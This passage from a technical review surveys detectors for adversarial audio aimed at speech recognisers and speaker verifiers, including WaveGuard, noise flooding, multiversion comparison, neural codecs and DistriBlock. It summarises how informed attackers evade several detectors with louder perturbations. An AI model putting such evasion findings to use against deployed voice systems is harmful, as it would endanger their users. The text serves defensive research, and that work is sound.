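| Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Mel | Linear | Inverse mel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0 dB | 0.764 | 0.784 | 0.807 |
| Bus | 10 dB | 0.917 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Bus | 20 dB | 0.933 | 0.974 | 0.986 |
| Cafeteria | 0 dB | 0.523 | 0.532 | 0.550 |
| Cafeteria | 10 dB | 0.605 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| Cafeteria | 20 dB | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.888 |
| Kitchen | 0 dB | 0.541 | 0.533 | 0.511 |
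| Kitchen | 10 dB | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.562 |
| Kitchen | 20 dB | 0.858 | 0.876 | 0.791 |

The type of noise matters as much as the amount. With inverse mel features, bus noise as loud as the speech hurt detection less than kitchen noise with a hundredth of the speech's power. At 0 dB, results in kitchen and cafeteria noise were close to chance with every feature, between 0.50 and 0.56.

Kitchen noise also reverses the ranking of the features. Nielsen and Tan found that its average spectrum is much flatter than those of the other noises. At the same overall signal-to-noise ratio, a flat noise has more of its power at high frequencies than a low rumble does. It therefore masks the band where the inverse mel filters have their finest resolution. The linear and ordinary mel filters still have some resolution at lower frequencies, where speech is stronger and the noise relatively weaker. Bus noise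 is presumably concentrated at low frequencies, which leaves the high band clear. The advantage of inverse mel filters thus depends on the background being quiet at high frequencies.

Averaged over all noises and levels, inverse gammatone features scored highest at 0.813, followed by inverse mel at 0.780, linear at 0.771 and mel at 0.719. Nearly all of the gap between the top two comes from speech-shaped noise, where inverse gammatone reached 0.890 and inverse mel 0.721. Across the other five noises, inverse gammatone averaged 0.797 and inverse mel 0.792, so the overall gap is weak evidence for choosing inverse gammatone over inverse mel.

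The next experiment tested the detectors on noise they had not trained on, which is closer to real use. Networks trained on the five noises other than babble averaged 0.805 on babble with inverse mel features, slightly below the 0.840 of networks trained on babble itself. Training on babble alone and testing on the other five gave 0.705, so training on varied noise seems to help.

Detectors trained only on clean audio averaged between 0.68 and 0.75 across all the noises, depending on the features. Inverse mel features, at 0.719, no longer did better than ordinary mel features, at 0.732. More surprisingly, ordinary mel features did no better with perfectly matched training noise (0.719) than with none. For those features at least, the noise probably hides the trace rather than just being unfamiliar to the detector, so more training can't recover it.

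Nielsen and Tan added the noise after making the attacks, though, and left its effect on the attacks for later work. Carlini and Wagner's attack is fragile, so the noise may have disabled many of the adversarial blocks, and missing those would let no attack through. An attack that works in a noisy kitchen needs a louder perturbation, which might be easier to detect. The experiment therefore overstates how much protection noise removes, by an unknown amount.

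### What a lower AUC says about false alarms

False alarms on noisy benign speech matter whether or not the attacks still work, but AUC doesn't measure them directly because it depends only on the order of the scores. The scores for the ten invented recordings in the first section give an AUC of 0.88, and a threshold of 0.5 flags one of the five benign clips. If background noise raised all ten scores by 0.35, their order and the AUC would not change, but the same threshold would flag three of the benign clips.

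Noise could also lower the attacks' scores and leave the benign scores unchanged, in which case the AUC would fall without any extra false alarms. So a fall from 0.98 to 0.72 shows that no threshold can separate the groups as well as before. It doesn't show whether the operator will see more missed attacks, more false alarms or both, because that depends on where the threshold was and which scores moved.

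We can estimate how many attacks a detector would still catch if the operator set the threshold to keep false alarms rare. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches about 72% of attacked blocks at a 1% false positive rate. At an AUC of 0.89, roughly the inverse mel result for cafeteria noise at 20 dB, it catches 27%, and at 0.72 it catches 7%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but a drop in AUC that looks modest can make a detector miss most attacks at the low false positive rates operators would want.

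A false-alarm rate per block also understates the problem for a whole recording. Ten seconds of speech contain 19 full blocks. If one flagged block were enough to raise the alarm, and errors in different blocks were independent, a 1% rate per block would become 17% per recording. Nielsen and Tan did not study how to combine block scores, but a sensible rule, such as averaging them, would do better than relying on a single flagged block.

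Wang and colleagues measured differences in false alarm rates that a single AUC may not show. They trained their detector for speaker verification only on benign audio, so every attack in the test is new to it. It learns a sphere around the features of benign clips and flags whatever falls outside. The plain version, trained on audiobooks, flagged 8.0% of benign audiobook clips and 65.7% of benign YouTube clips at the same threshold. The YouTube clips have background noise, several speakers and different encoding, so noise is only one possible cause.

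The best version also used benign YouTube clips in training, to bring the two collections closer together. Its AUC was 0.95, but it missed 11.2% of the attacks and flagged 19.9% of benign YouTube clips, compared with 2.6% of audiobooks. A service that rejected flagged calls would turn away about one in five honest callers if their audio resembled the YouTube clips.

Even that AUC may overstate how well the detector recognises attacks. About 93% of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' dataset had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a phone's microphone, while the benign clips came straight from their source collections. A detector could score well by recognising the playback, and the test has no benign clips played back in the same way to rule this out. Playback traces are easy to find. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) notes that linear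 cepstral features are a preferred choice for detecting replayed speech because they expose the frequency response of the recording and playback equipment. This sensitivity could also cause false alarms when a customer buys a new phone.

### Newer trained detectors

Trained classifiers for speech-recogniser input have advanced less than one might expect. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for robots and similar systems, still cites Samizade and colleagues for this approach. Wang and colleagues' detector provides the clearest recent test on unseen attacks, but they did not vary background noise at controlled levels, so they have no results comparable to Nielsen and Tan's for an unseen noise.

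Other recent classifiers use different evidence, such as inconsistent reasoning. *SARA* (2026), which studies audio-language models that explain whether a voice is fake, found that acoustic perturbations made the models' reasoning less consistent. A classifier built on measures of this consistency detected the perturbations with an F1 score of 77% (F1 combines precision and the true positive rate). Ordinary noise could plausibly have the same effect, in which case the measures would be a poor guide to whether anyone intended harm.

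Research on detecting fake speech gives further reason to doubt that a classifier will generalise to new attacks by itself. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) tested simple classifiers on every layer of WavLM, a large network pretrained on speech, and all of them failed against two adversarial attacks. The paper suggests adversarial training, or using evidence other than acoustic artefacts.

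Adversarial training against one kind of attack can also fail to protect against another. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026), training a fake-speech detector on added noise did not protect it against attacks that filter real-world recordings. This was a single untuned attempt, so a better one might do more. Training on worst-case filters cut the equal error rate under a filter attack from 14.0% to 6.9%, but raised it on clean audio by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

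Some newer work on speech recognisers detects adversarial audio without training a detection network. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) runs the recogniser at several levels of numerical precision, compares the transcripts, and uses only a simple statistical fit to decide how much disagreement is suspicious.

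## Does the transcript change when the audio is slightly altered?

Precision-Varying Prediction compares several transcripts of the same recording, and many other detectors do something similar. They rely on the fragility that Carlini and Wagner noticed in adversarial audio. The attacker fits a quiet perturbation to one exact recording and one model. The model then usually scores the attacker's sentence only slightly above the original, so a small alteration to the sound can reverse the result. Ordinary speech should have a wider margin. People pronounce "lights" in thousands of slightly different ways, and a recogniser that has learned from many of them should still write "lights" after some rounding or filtering.

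### The test

Hussain and colleagues give the general form. If C(x) is the transcript of a recording x, and g is some mild alteration, the detector flags x when

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

where d is a distance between two texts and t is the threshold. FIRM is one case of this test, with a random filter as g and the word error rate as d. Hussain and colleagues use the character error rate. Neither transcript is a trusted reference here, so they divide the number of edits by the length of the longer one, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

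Here are four invented recordings, with a threshold of 0.33:

| Recording | Transcript | Transcript of altered copy | Edits / length | Character error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, quiet room | turn the lights off | turn the light off | 1/19 | 0.05 | – |
| The same clip, attacked | open the back door | turn the light of | 11/18 | 0.61 | alarm |
| Benign, caller on a windy street | call doctor lane | called after rain | 8/17 | 0.47 | alarm |
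| The first clip, attacked differently | turn the lights on | turn the lights off | 2/19 | 0.11 | – |

The test classifies the first two recordings correctly. The windy call sets off a false alarm because the recogniser could barely transcribe it even before the alteration. A threshold of 0.5 would let that call through and still catch the first attack, but no sensible threshold would catch the last one, where the attacker changed a single short word. The test measures how many letters change, which can be very different from how much the meaning changes. WaveGuard's definition of an adversarial example might exclude the last recording, because the definition requires a large enough difference from the original transcript.

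### Cutting the recording short

One of the simplest alterations is to remove the end of the recording. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that does this, which Tao and colleagues compared with FIRM. It transcribes the first part of the recording separately and compares the result with the opening of the full transcript. A recogniser uses surrounding sounds to decide what was said at each moment, so cutting ordinary speech in half removes some context but leaves most words intact. A perturbation fitted to the whole recording may need all of it to work.

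In one benign example, the full transcript was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half of the audio gave "then good bye said the raps". The only mistake is in the last word, probably because the cut damaged it. In an attacked example, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half of the audio gave "he goes cancer".

Yang and colleagues compared the transcript of a recording's first half with the first half of the full transcript. They tested this method against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, using 50 clips each from Common Voice and LibriSpeech. Measuring the difference by word error rate gave an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, while a small network they trained to classify the clips directly reached only 0.712 and 0.645. The best AUC, 0.969, came from using the first four-fifths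 of the recording and character error rate. They didn't test the method on one-word commands, which are too short to split usefully.

They also tested attackers who knew about the comparison and concluded that the method resists them, but their results are weaker than that conclusion suggests. When the attacker had prepared for the same cutting point that the detector used, the AUC fell to 0.607. Choosing the cutting point at random worked better, but against an attacker who had prepared for three points, the AUC was still only 0.785 with word error rate and 0.832 with character error rate. Hussain and colleagues report that attacks in a 2020 re-evaluation fooled the detector every time, with very little added perturbation.

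### WaveGuard's five alterations

WaveGuard keeps the whole recording and changes the sound instead. Hussain and colleagues tried five ways of doing this.

- Quantisation rounds every sample to a coarser scale. A 16-bit recording has 65,536 possible levels, and rounding to 6 bits leaves 64, which are 1,024 of the old levels apart. A perturbation of at most 100 levels pushes no more than about one sample in ten onto a different step. The rounding also adds errors of up to 512 levels, which nobody has fitted to the model.
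- Resampling reduces the recording to 6,000 samples a second and then interpolates back to 16,000. Everything above 3 kHz disappears.
- Filtering finds the centre of the recording's energy on the frequency axis, then strongly reduces frequencies above 1.5 times that value or below a tenth of it.
- Mel inversion turns the sound into a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and rebuilds a waveform from it. A mel spectrogram records how strong each frequency is but omits its phase, meaning how far each wave is through its cycle. The software has to estimate the phase, so the new waveform differs from the old one even if the words sound the same.
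- Linear prediction describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 samples before it, plus a remainder.

In symbols, the last of these is

x[n] = Σ a_k · x[n−k] + e[n], summed over k = 1 to 20

The weights a_k roughly capture the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. The remainder e[n] captures the sound that enters it, either the buzz of the vocal cords or the hiss of breath. WaveGuard recalculates the weights for each 25-millisecond window, keeps them, and replaces the remainder with random noise. The result should sound something like a whisper.

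Hussain and colleagues used 100 Common Voice clips and four attacks. Three were targeted: Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, and the masked and echo-resistant attacks by Qin and colleagues on Lingvo. The fourth was a universal perturbation, a single sound that garbles the transcript of almost any recording an attacker adds it to. It worked against DeepSpeech on 81% of the clips.

| Alteration | AUC, three targeted attacks | AUC, universal | Accuracy, universal | Benign clips flagged, DeepSpeech |
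|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.00 | 0.91 | 88% | 0 of 100 |
| Quantisation | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92 | 88% | at most 3 |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.92 | 86% | at most 1 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 92% | 0 |
| Linear prediction | 1.00 | 0.91 | 83% | 0 |

Hussain and colleagues plot false positive rates as curves and don't list them for each alteration, so the last column is inferred from their accuracy figures. For example, linear prediction classified all 200 clips correctly in the test of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so it flagged none of the 100 benign ones. Filtering classified 99.5% correctly, which means it made one error, but that error could have been either a false alarm or a missed attack.

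These are excellent results for benign speech, though they come from only 100 clips. FIRM had a 5.7% false positive rate on the same collection and recogniser, so false alarms seem to depend a lot on the choice of alteration and threshold.

For each alteration, WaveGuard used the same threshold and the same benign clips for both attacks on DeepSpeech. By the same arithmetic, linear prediction's 83% accuracy on the universal attack means 34 errors, all of them missed attacks. Mel inversion missed 16. Some of these may have been harmless, since 19% of the universal perturbations did not garble the transcript much. But the misses are plausible, because an untargeted attack leaves a transcript that is already close to nonsense or to the original, and altering the audio may not change it much. WaveGuard's approach also works poorly on audio-language models.

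### WaveGuard against an attacker who knows about it

Hussain and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows exactly which alteration the detector uses and needs the original and the altered copy to give matching transcripts. The table shows how loud the perturbation's peak was relative to the recording's, how often the model wrote exactly the attacker's sentence, and how well the detector did. The last column again follows from the accuracy figures, since the thresholds had not changed.

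| Alteration | Relative loudness | Exact attack success rate | AUC | Attacked clips missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 91% | 0.45 | nearly all |
| Quantisation | −36.7 dB | 100% | 0.11 | nearly all |
| Resampling | −32.7 dB | 100% | 0.31 | all |
| Linear prediction | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0.94 | 28 of 100 |
| Linear prediction | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0.77 | 55 |
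| Linear prediction | −16.7 dB | 100% | 0.21 | all |
| Mel inversion | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0.97 | 9 |
| Mel inversion | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0.92 | 32 |
| Mel inversion | −15.1 dB | 100% | 0.48 | all |

Filtering is almost useless against this attacker, who only has to make the perturbation about 1 dB louder to get past it. Quantisation and resampling force the attacker to add 9 and 13 dB, but the perturbations are still quieter than −31 dB, a level Hussain and colleagues compare to the background noise in a quiet room when someone is talking. An AUC of 0.11 means that attacked clips usually changed less than benign ones, because the attacker had prepared for the rounding.

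Yang and colleagues had already found that simple alterations give little protection. Attackers who knew about the defence made their chosen sentence survive downsampling, quantisation and median smoothing at least 90% of the time, again with louder perturbations.

Mel inversion and linear prediction were much harder to evade. To defeat them completely, the attacker needed perturbations about 30 times the amplitude that works on an undefended recogniser. Hussain and colleagues suggest this is because both alterations keep mainly the parts of the audio that matter for hearing speech, so the attacker has to change the speech itself. They recommend mel inversion for systems that serve the public, because it caught the most attacks at very low false positive rates.

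Linear prediction still missed 28 of 100 attacked clips when the perturbation was only slightly louder than the noise in a quiet room. Many of those clips may not have carried the attacker's exact sentence, since only 43% of all attempts did, but an attacker who can try repeatedly would have a decent chance of getting it through.

A person in the room might notice noise at −15 dB, but nobody will notice it in a file that is uploaded to a transcription service and never played aloud. Louder noise should be easier for a signal-based detector to find, though, so a system that ran both kinds of test could be harder to evade. Hussain and colleagues didn't test such a combination.

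Making the perturbation louder doesn't help an attacker who ignores the detector. Mel inversion and linear prediction still classified at least 97% of clips correctly at every volume tested, including one nearly as loud as the speech. When Hussain and colleagues first tried a cruder version of the informed attack on linear prediction, the detector also caught everything at every volume. Only a better attack exposed its limits, so a detector that withstands one informed attack may just have been tested against a weak one.

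### Adding noise until the answer changes

WaveGuard applies one fixed alteration and checks whether the output changes. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018) instead adds random noise in small steps until the model's output changes, and uses the amount of noise as the detection score. A low score suggests an attack.

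Their model was a small network that recognises single spoken commands, and the attack was the black-box one by Alzantot and colleagues. They tried noise across the whole spectrum and noise in four separate bands of 2 kHz each, then trained a classifier on all five scores together. The test set had 856 adversarial clips and 900 benign ones. Their paper gives precision and the true positive rate, from which we can work out the false positive rate:

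| Noise band | True positive rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole spectrum | 93.1% | 89.8% | about 10% |
| 0–2 kHz | 94.5% | 88.3% | about 12% |
| 6–8 kHz | 91.5% | 82.0% | about 19% |
| All five scores combined | 93.5% | 91.8% | about 8% |

High-frequency noise worked worst for noise flooding, which measures how much noise it takes to change the model's output. Rajaratnam and Kalita point out that speech carries most of its information at low frequencies, so adding noise there is a better test of how stable the output is. MEH-FEST worked best at the top of the spectrum because it measures what the attacker has added to the audio.

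Even the combined version flagged about one benign command in thirteen, which would frustrate callers using a voice-operated phone menu. It performed about as well as an ensemble of compression and filtering tests that Rajaratnam and Kalita published with another colleague earlier that year. Rajaratnam and Kalita did not test an attacker who knew about the noise, and they say such an attacker might well evade detection.

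### Asking other recognisers

A perturbation fitted to one model may not affect another, so a detector can change the recogniser instead of the audio. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, borrowed this idea from software engineering, where several teams write the same program independently so that a single bug is unlikely to affect every version.

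Researchers attacked one version of DeepSpeech and compared its transcripts with those from Google Cloud Speech, Amazon Transcribe and the next version of DeepSpeech. In one attacked clip, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't". The attacked version transcribed this as "A sight for sore eyes" and the newer version as "I wish you live", while the Google and Amazon services transcribed it correctly.

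Recognisers often choose different spellings for the same sounds, which would cause false alarms. Zeng and colleagues reduced this problem by converting each word into a code for its pronunciation before comparing the texts. With one measure of similarity, based on the overlap between sets of words, the codes cut the false positive rate for the pair of commercial services from 7.92% to 0.63%. Another measure did better still, and they used it for the main tests, with 2,400 benign LibriSpeech clips and 2,400 adversarial ones:

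| Recognisers compared with the target | False positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer DeepSpeech | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google Cloud Speech | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 0.04% | 0.21% |

These are among the lowest error rates of any method so far. The first row is perhaps the most striking, because the newer DeepSpeech had the same architecture as the target, with some implementation improvements, yet the attacks almost never worked on both. The false positive rate fell as recognisers were added, even though each one could have created more chances for a false alarm, because a trained classifier used all the similarity scores together rather than only the worst one.

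However, the benign clips were clear readings of audiobooks, which good recognisers transcribe similarly. The method also depends on attacks failing to transfer between recognisers. Zeng and colleagues tried and failed to make recordings that fooled two at once, and called it an open question whether anyone could. Hussain and colleagues describe a later attack, *Devil's Whisper*, which hid commands in music and got 98% of them to work on voice assistants from Google, Microsoft and Amazon without access to the models. This makes the assumption look less safe than it did in 2018, though it doesn't establish that one recording can make several recognisers write the same sentence.

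### Speaker verification

In speaker verification, the detector checks whether the match score changes when the audio is altered. In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 15 ways to distort audio before choosing which to use. For each, they measured how much more the score changed for attacked recordings than for benign ones, first with an ordinary attacker and then with one who knew about the distortion. The match score runs from −1 to 1.

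| Distortion | Gap, ordinary attacker | Gap, informed attacker | Extra time, relative to the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added white noise | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.006 |
| Quantisation | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Compression with a codec | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.026 |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.036 |
| Filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.031 |
| Mel inversion | 0.40 | 0.48 | 295 |
| Linear prediction | 0.17 | 0.16 | 16.1 |

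The scores for resampling and filtering became negative, meaning informed attacks were more stable than benign speech, as in WaveGuard's tests. Mel inversion and linear prediction again lost little or no effectiveness against the informed attacker, but they took far too long relative to the speaker-verification model, so FraudWhistler leaves them out. Plain white noise was nearly as resistant and took almost no time to apply. One likely reason for its resistance is that the noise is different every time, so the attacker can't prepare for the exact values.

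FraudWhistler makes distorted copies of a recording with six techniques: noise, quantisation, compression, added echoes, and the removal of short stretches of sound or of some frequencies. It summarises how the match score varies across the copies, and a classifier trained only on benign recordings decides whether the variation is abnormal. FraudWhistler identified 98.7% of adversarial recordings from five attacks, and 84% in the worst case with an informed attacker. Performance on benign recordings dropped by 6.1%. If that figure is the share of benign recordings wrongly flagged, a bank using the system would challenge about one honest caller in sixteen.

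### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec compresses sound into short codes from a learned codebook and then rebuilds the sound from them. The codebook has little room for anything beyond what matters in typical audio, so the rebuilt version should lose a faint perturbation while keeping the voice. In *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) compare a recording's match scores before and after this process and flag the recording if they differ too much. They set the threshold using only benign recordings, by choosing how many of them they were willing to flag.

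They tested 15 versions of six codecs on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from online videos, which is more varied than audiobooks. The Descript Audio Codec family did best. The table shows how one version performed against a white-box attack at three strengths. The second column gives the unprotected verifier's equal error rate under attack; the rate on benign audio is 2.88%.

| Attack strength | Equal error rate under attack | Caught at a 5% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
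|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 74.1% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 83.3% |

The weakest attack is the hardest to detect, yet it still severely degrades the verifier. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer weak attacks, as they had with MEH-FEST. Here, though, the detector would still catch most of them, missing one in six at the 0.1% setting.

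Detection depends strongly on the codec's settings. EnCodec, another well-known codec, caught only 48.5% of the medium-strength attacks at a 5% false positive rate when it compressed the sound to 1.5 kilobits a second, the lowest rate in the comparison. Its scores for benign and adversarial recordings overlapped heavily, probably because compression this severe damages the speaker's voice as well as the perturbation. The codec itself is probably not the problem, since EnCodec caught 95.9% of the strongest attacks at a 1% false positive rate in figures that Chen and colleagues reproduce from earlier work.

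An older version of the method, in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021), used a neural vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from a spectrogram. The paper left testing against attackers who know about the detector for future work, and Chen and colleagues didn't test against them either.

The best evidence on informed attacks comes from speech recognition. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* passes every recording through a codec before transcription to protect the recogniser. An attack designed without accounting for the codec raised the word error rate of Whisper, a widely used recogniser, from 5% to 38%. Passing the attacked audio through a codec lowered it to between 9% and 11%.

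A standard informed attack, with a limit five times as large, still left the word error rate at about 7%. This should have raised suspicion, because an attacker who knows more and can change more ought to do at least as well. The paper found that the attack made almost no progress through the codec. A second informed attack, which better accounted for how a codec chooses its codes, did much more damage.

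The better attack also changed which codec setting looked best. These codecs work in stages, each encoding what the previous stages missed, so using more stages preserves more detail. Against the uninformed attack, a moderate number of stages tended to give the lowest error, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation. The better attack largely removed this advantage, so tuning the codec against the uninformed attack would have been a poor way to choose the number of stages.

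These experiments covered only attacks that aim to cause errors, and they measured protection rather than detection. An attack could spoil the transcripts with and without the codec in different ways, and a detector that compared the two would still catch it. Speaker verification may be more exposed than speech recognition, because the attacker has to keep only one number steady rather than a whole sentence. Hussain and colleagues give a similar reason why altering the input fails to protect image classifiers, which output a single label.

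### What the extra runs cost

All of these detectors add work before the system can answer.

| Method | Extra work for each recording |
|---|---|
| Temporal dependency | One more transcription of part of the recording, so about 50% more computing when that part is half |
| WaveGuard | One more transcription, plus the alteration |
| Noise flooding | One more run of the model for every noise step, in every band |
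| Multiversion detection | One transcription by each additional recogniser |
| FraudWhistler | At least six more runs of the verifier, plus the distortions |
| Neural codec | One pass through the codec and one more run of the verifier |

Hussain and colleagues timed WaveGuard on an ordinary processor. DeepSpeech took an average of 2.54 seconds to transcribe each clip. Quantisation added 0.001 seconds, filtering 0.035, resampling 0.148, mel inversion 0.569 and linear prediction 0.781. If the two transcriptions run side by side, the alteration is the only added delay, so mel inversion would make the answer about 22% slower. Transcribing each clip twice still doubles the computing.

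Noise flooding takes the most computation on benign recordings, because the search stops as soon as the model's answer changes, and that takes longer when nobody has attacked the clip. If the search allowed 20 steps in each band, a benign clip that used them all would need 100 extra runs to produce its five scores. This may be acceptable for a tiny model that recognises ten words, but hardly for a large one. Multiversion detection with commercial services adds their fees and sends every customer's voice to another company.

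### When benign output is unstable

These methods share a weakness in assuming that benign speech gives nearly the same output after an alteration, or from another recogniser. WaveGuard's thresholds already allow between 26% and 48% of the characters to change before it raises an alarm, and it reached its low false positive rates on short read sentences. Yang and colleagues found that downsampling to 8 kHz multiplied DeepSpeech's transcription errors on benign clips by 3.87 for LibriSpeech but only 1.13 for Common Voice, so the effect of an alteration can depend heavily on the recordings. The accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' detector fell below 80% when the second recogniser was Kaldi, which transcribed benign audio less accurately.

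## What do the model's own probabilities and internal states reveal?

A recogniser's probabilities show how close each decision was, so they can reveal a fragile output without altering the audio. This could help detect the attack in the last section that changed "turn the lights off" to "turn the lights on". Comparing transcripts did not detect it, but the probabilities may show that the recogniser nearly wrote "off".

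### Measuring doubt at each step

Suppose a recogniser gives letter probabilities for every frame and has only five symbols to choose from. These are invented probabilities for two neighbouring frames, just after the "o" in the last word:

| | Benign, frame 1 | Benign, frame 2 | Attacked, frame 1 | Attacked, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| n | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
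| v | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| t | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| blank | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Maximum** | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| **Median** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| **Entropy** | 0.22 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

The transcript shows only the chosen letter, "f" for the benign clip and "n" for the attacked one. The statistics in the last three rows also preserve the model's uncertainty about each letter.

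The maximum is the probability of the winning symbol. The median is the probability of the symbol in the middle of the ranking. In a real vocabulary of hundreds or thousands of tokens, the middle one hardly fits the sound at all, so a higher median means that some probability has leaked to implausible tokens. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p(i) · ln p(i), summed over all tokens i

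The entropy of the first benign frame is −(0.96 · ln 0.96 + 4 · 0.01 · ln 0.01) = 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With five tokens, it is highest when they are all equally likely, at ln 5, or 1.61.

Another statistic compares neighbouring steps. A speech sound usually lasts for several frames, so the probabilities should change gradually. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change from one distribution p to the next distribution q:

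D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.01 between the two benign frames and 0.05 between the attacked ones. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so researchers also use a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

Poor audio can also make a recogniser uncertain, so a detector that relies on this uncertainty must be able to distinguish adversarial audio from natural speech that is hard to hear.

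### DistriBlock on clean and noisy speech

Pizarro and colleagues built DistriBlock from these statistics. At every step it computes the entropy, the maximum, minimum and median probability, and both divergences from the next step. It then summarises each of the six over the whole clip by its mean, median, minimum or maximum, which gives 24 possible scores.

The simplest detector fits a bell curve to the values of one score on benign clips and flags any recording whose value would be improbable under that curve, so it needs no examples of attacks. A second version takes a majority vote among three to nine such detectors. The third is a small neural network that Pizarro and colleagues trained on 80 attacked and 80 benign clips.

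They tested seven recognisers covering three architectures and four languages. For each, they compared 100 recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack with 100 benign clips, none longer than five seconds. They then repeated the comparison after adding echoes and background sounds to the benign clips. This noise was fairly strong, with average signal-to-noise ratios between 4.5 and 7.9 dB. Nielsen and Tan had added noise to both benign and attacked recordings, which mainly tests whether noise hides an attack. Adding it only to the benign clips is a better test of false alarms.

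The single-score detector in this table uses the median probability, averaged over the clip:

| Recogniser | Word error rate, clean / noisy | Single-score AUC, clean / noisy | Neural network AUC, clean / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 15.7% / 31.7% | 0.998 / 0.969 | 0.996 / 0.910 |
| LSTM, English | 5.4% / 8.5% | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.998 / 0.994 |
| LSTM with language model, English | 4.2% / 5.7% | 0.951 / 0.945 | 0.983 / 0.978 |
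| wav2vec, Mandarin | 4.4% / 8.5% | 0.990 / 0.957 | 0.985 / 0.943 |
| wav2vec, German | 8.7% / 16.1% | 0.998 / 0.986 | 0.964 / 0.907 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 4.8% / 7.4% | 0.989 / 0.957 | 0.999 / 0.980 |
| Transformer, English | 3.1% / 11.9% | 1.000 / 0.977 | 1.000 / 0.953 |
| **Average** | | **0.989 / 0.970** | **0.989 / 0.952** |

Noise doubled the Italian recogniser's errors and nearly quadrupled the English transformer's, but the single-score detector lost only 0.02 of its AUC on average, which is encouraging for natural speech. The noisy clips must have looked more like attacks than the clean ones did, but most could still be told apart from attacks. The neural network lost about twice as much AUC, perhaps because it had learned what benign speech looks like from only 80 clips.

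On the same recordings, the detector that separately transcribes part of a clip averaged 0.953 on clean speech and 0.933 on noisy speech. Noise flooding averaged 0.896 and 0.948, so it did better when the benign speech was noisy.

The two English LSTM recognisers differ only in that one also uses a language model to favour likely word sequences. With the language model, the single-score detector's AUC on clean speech fell from 0.999 to 0.951. The attacker's sentences were real sentences from the same speech collection, so the language model may have made the recogniser more confident in them. If so, an attack that produces a natural sentence would be harder to detect than one that produces an odd string of words.

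Pizarro and colleagues were surprised that the median worked best, and they do not settle on an explanation. Average entropy did about as well. The two divergences were less effective, possibly because five of the seven recognisers have a decoder. A decoder moves on to a new token at each step, so there is less reason to expect neighbouring distributions to be similar.

Even with an average AUC of about 0.98, a detector can miss a fair number of attacks when its threshold is strict. Pizarro and colleagues set thresholds to flag no more than 1% of benign clips where possible, then averaged the results over clean and noisy speech and over two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and one that hides its perturbation under louder sounds. The single-score detector classified 91.6% of recordings correctly, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Half of the recordings were attacks, so it must have caught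 about 84% of them. The same calculation gives only 64% for the English recogniser with a language model. The false alarm rate also exceeded the target in some cases, reaching 3% for one English recogniser and 4% for some of the voting detectors in German, although the test used so few clips that this could be chance.

DistriBlock did worse on untargeted attacks. The single-score detector's AUC was 0.87 for a white-box attack and 0.90 for one that removes parts of the spectrum. It was 0.60, not much better than guessing, for Alzantot and colleagues' black-box attack, which left more than half of the words intact. An attacker who doesn't care what the transcript says doesn't need to force the recogniser towards an unlikely sentence.

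The detector took about 20 milliseconds per clip on a data-centre graphics processor. It is most vulnerable to attackers who know which statistics it uses. Against them, its average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, depending on the version, though they had to make the perturbation much louder.

### Adding noise to the scores

Before a recogniser has probabilities it has logits, which are raw scores that can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

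p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of letter i. The gap between two logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In the invented example, the winning letter in the first attacked frame is ahead of the runner-up by ln(0.60/0.30), or 0.69. In the first benign frame the gap is ln(0.96/0.01), or 4.56.

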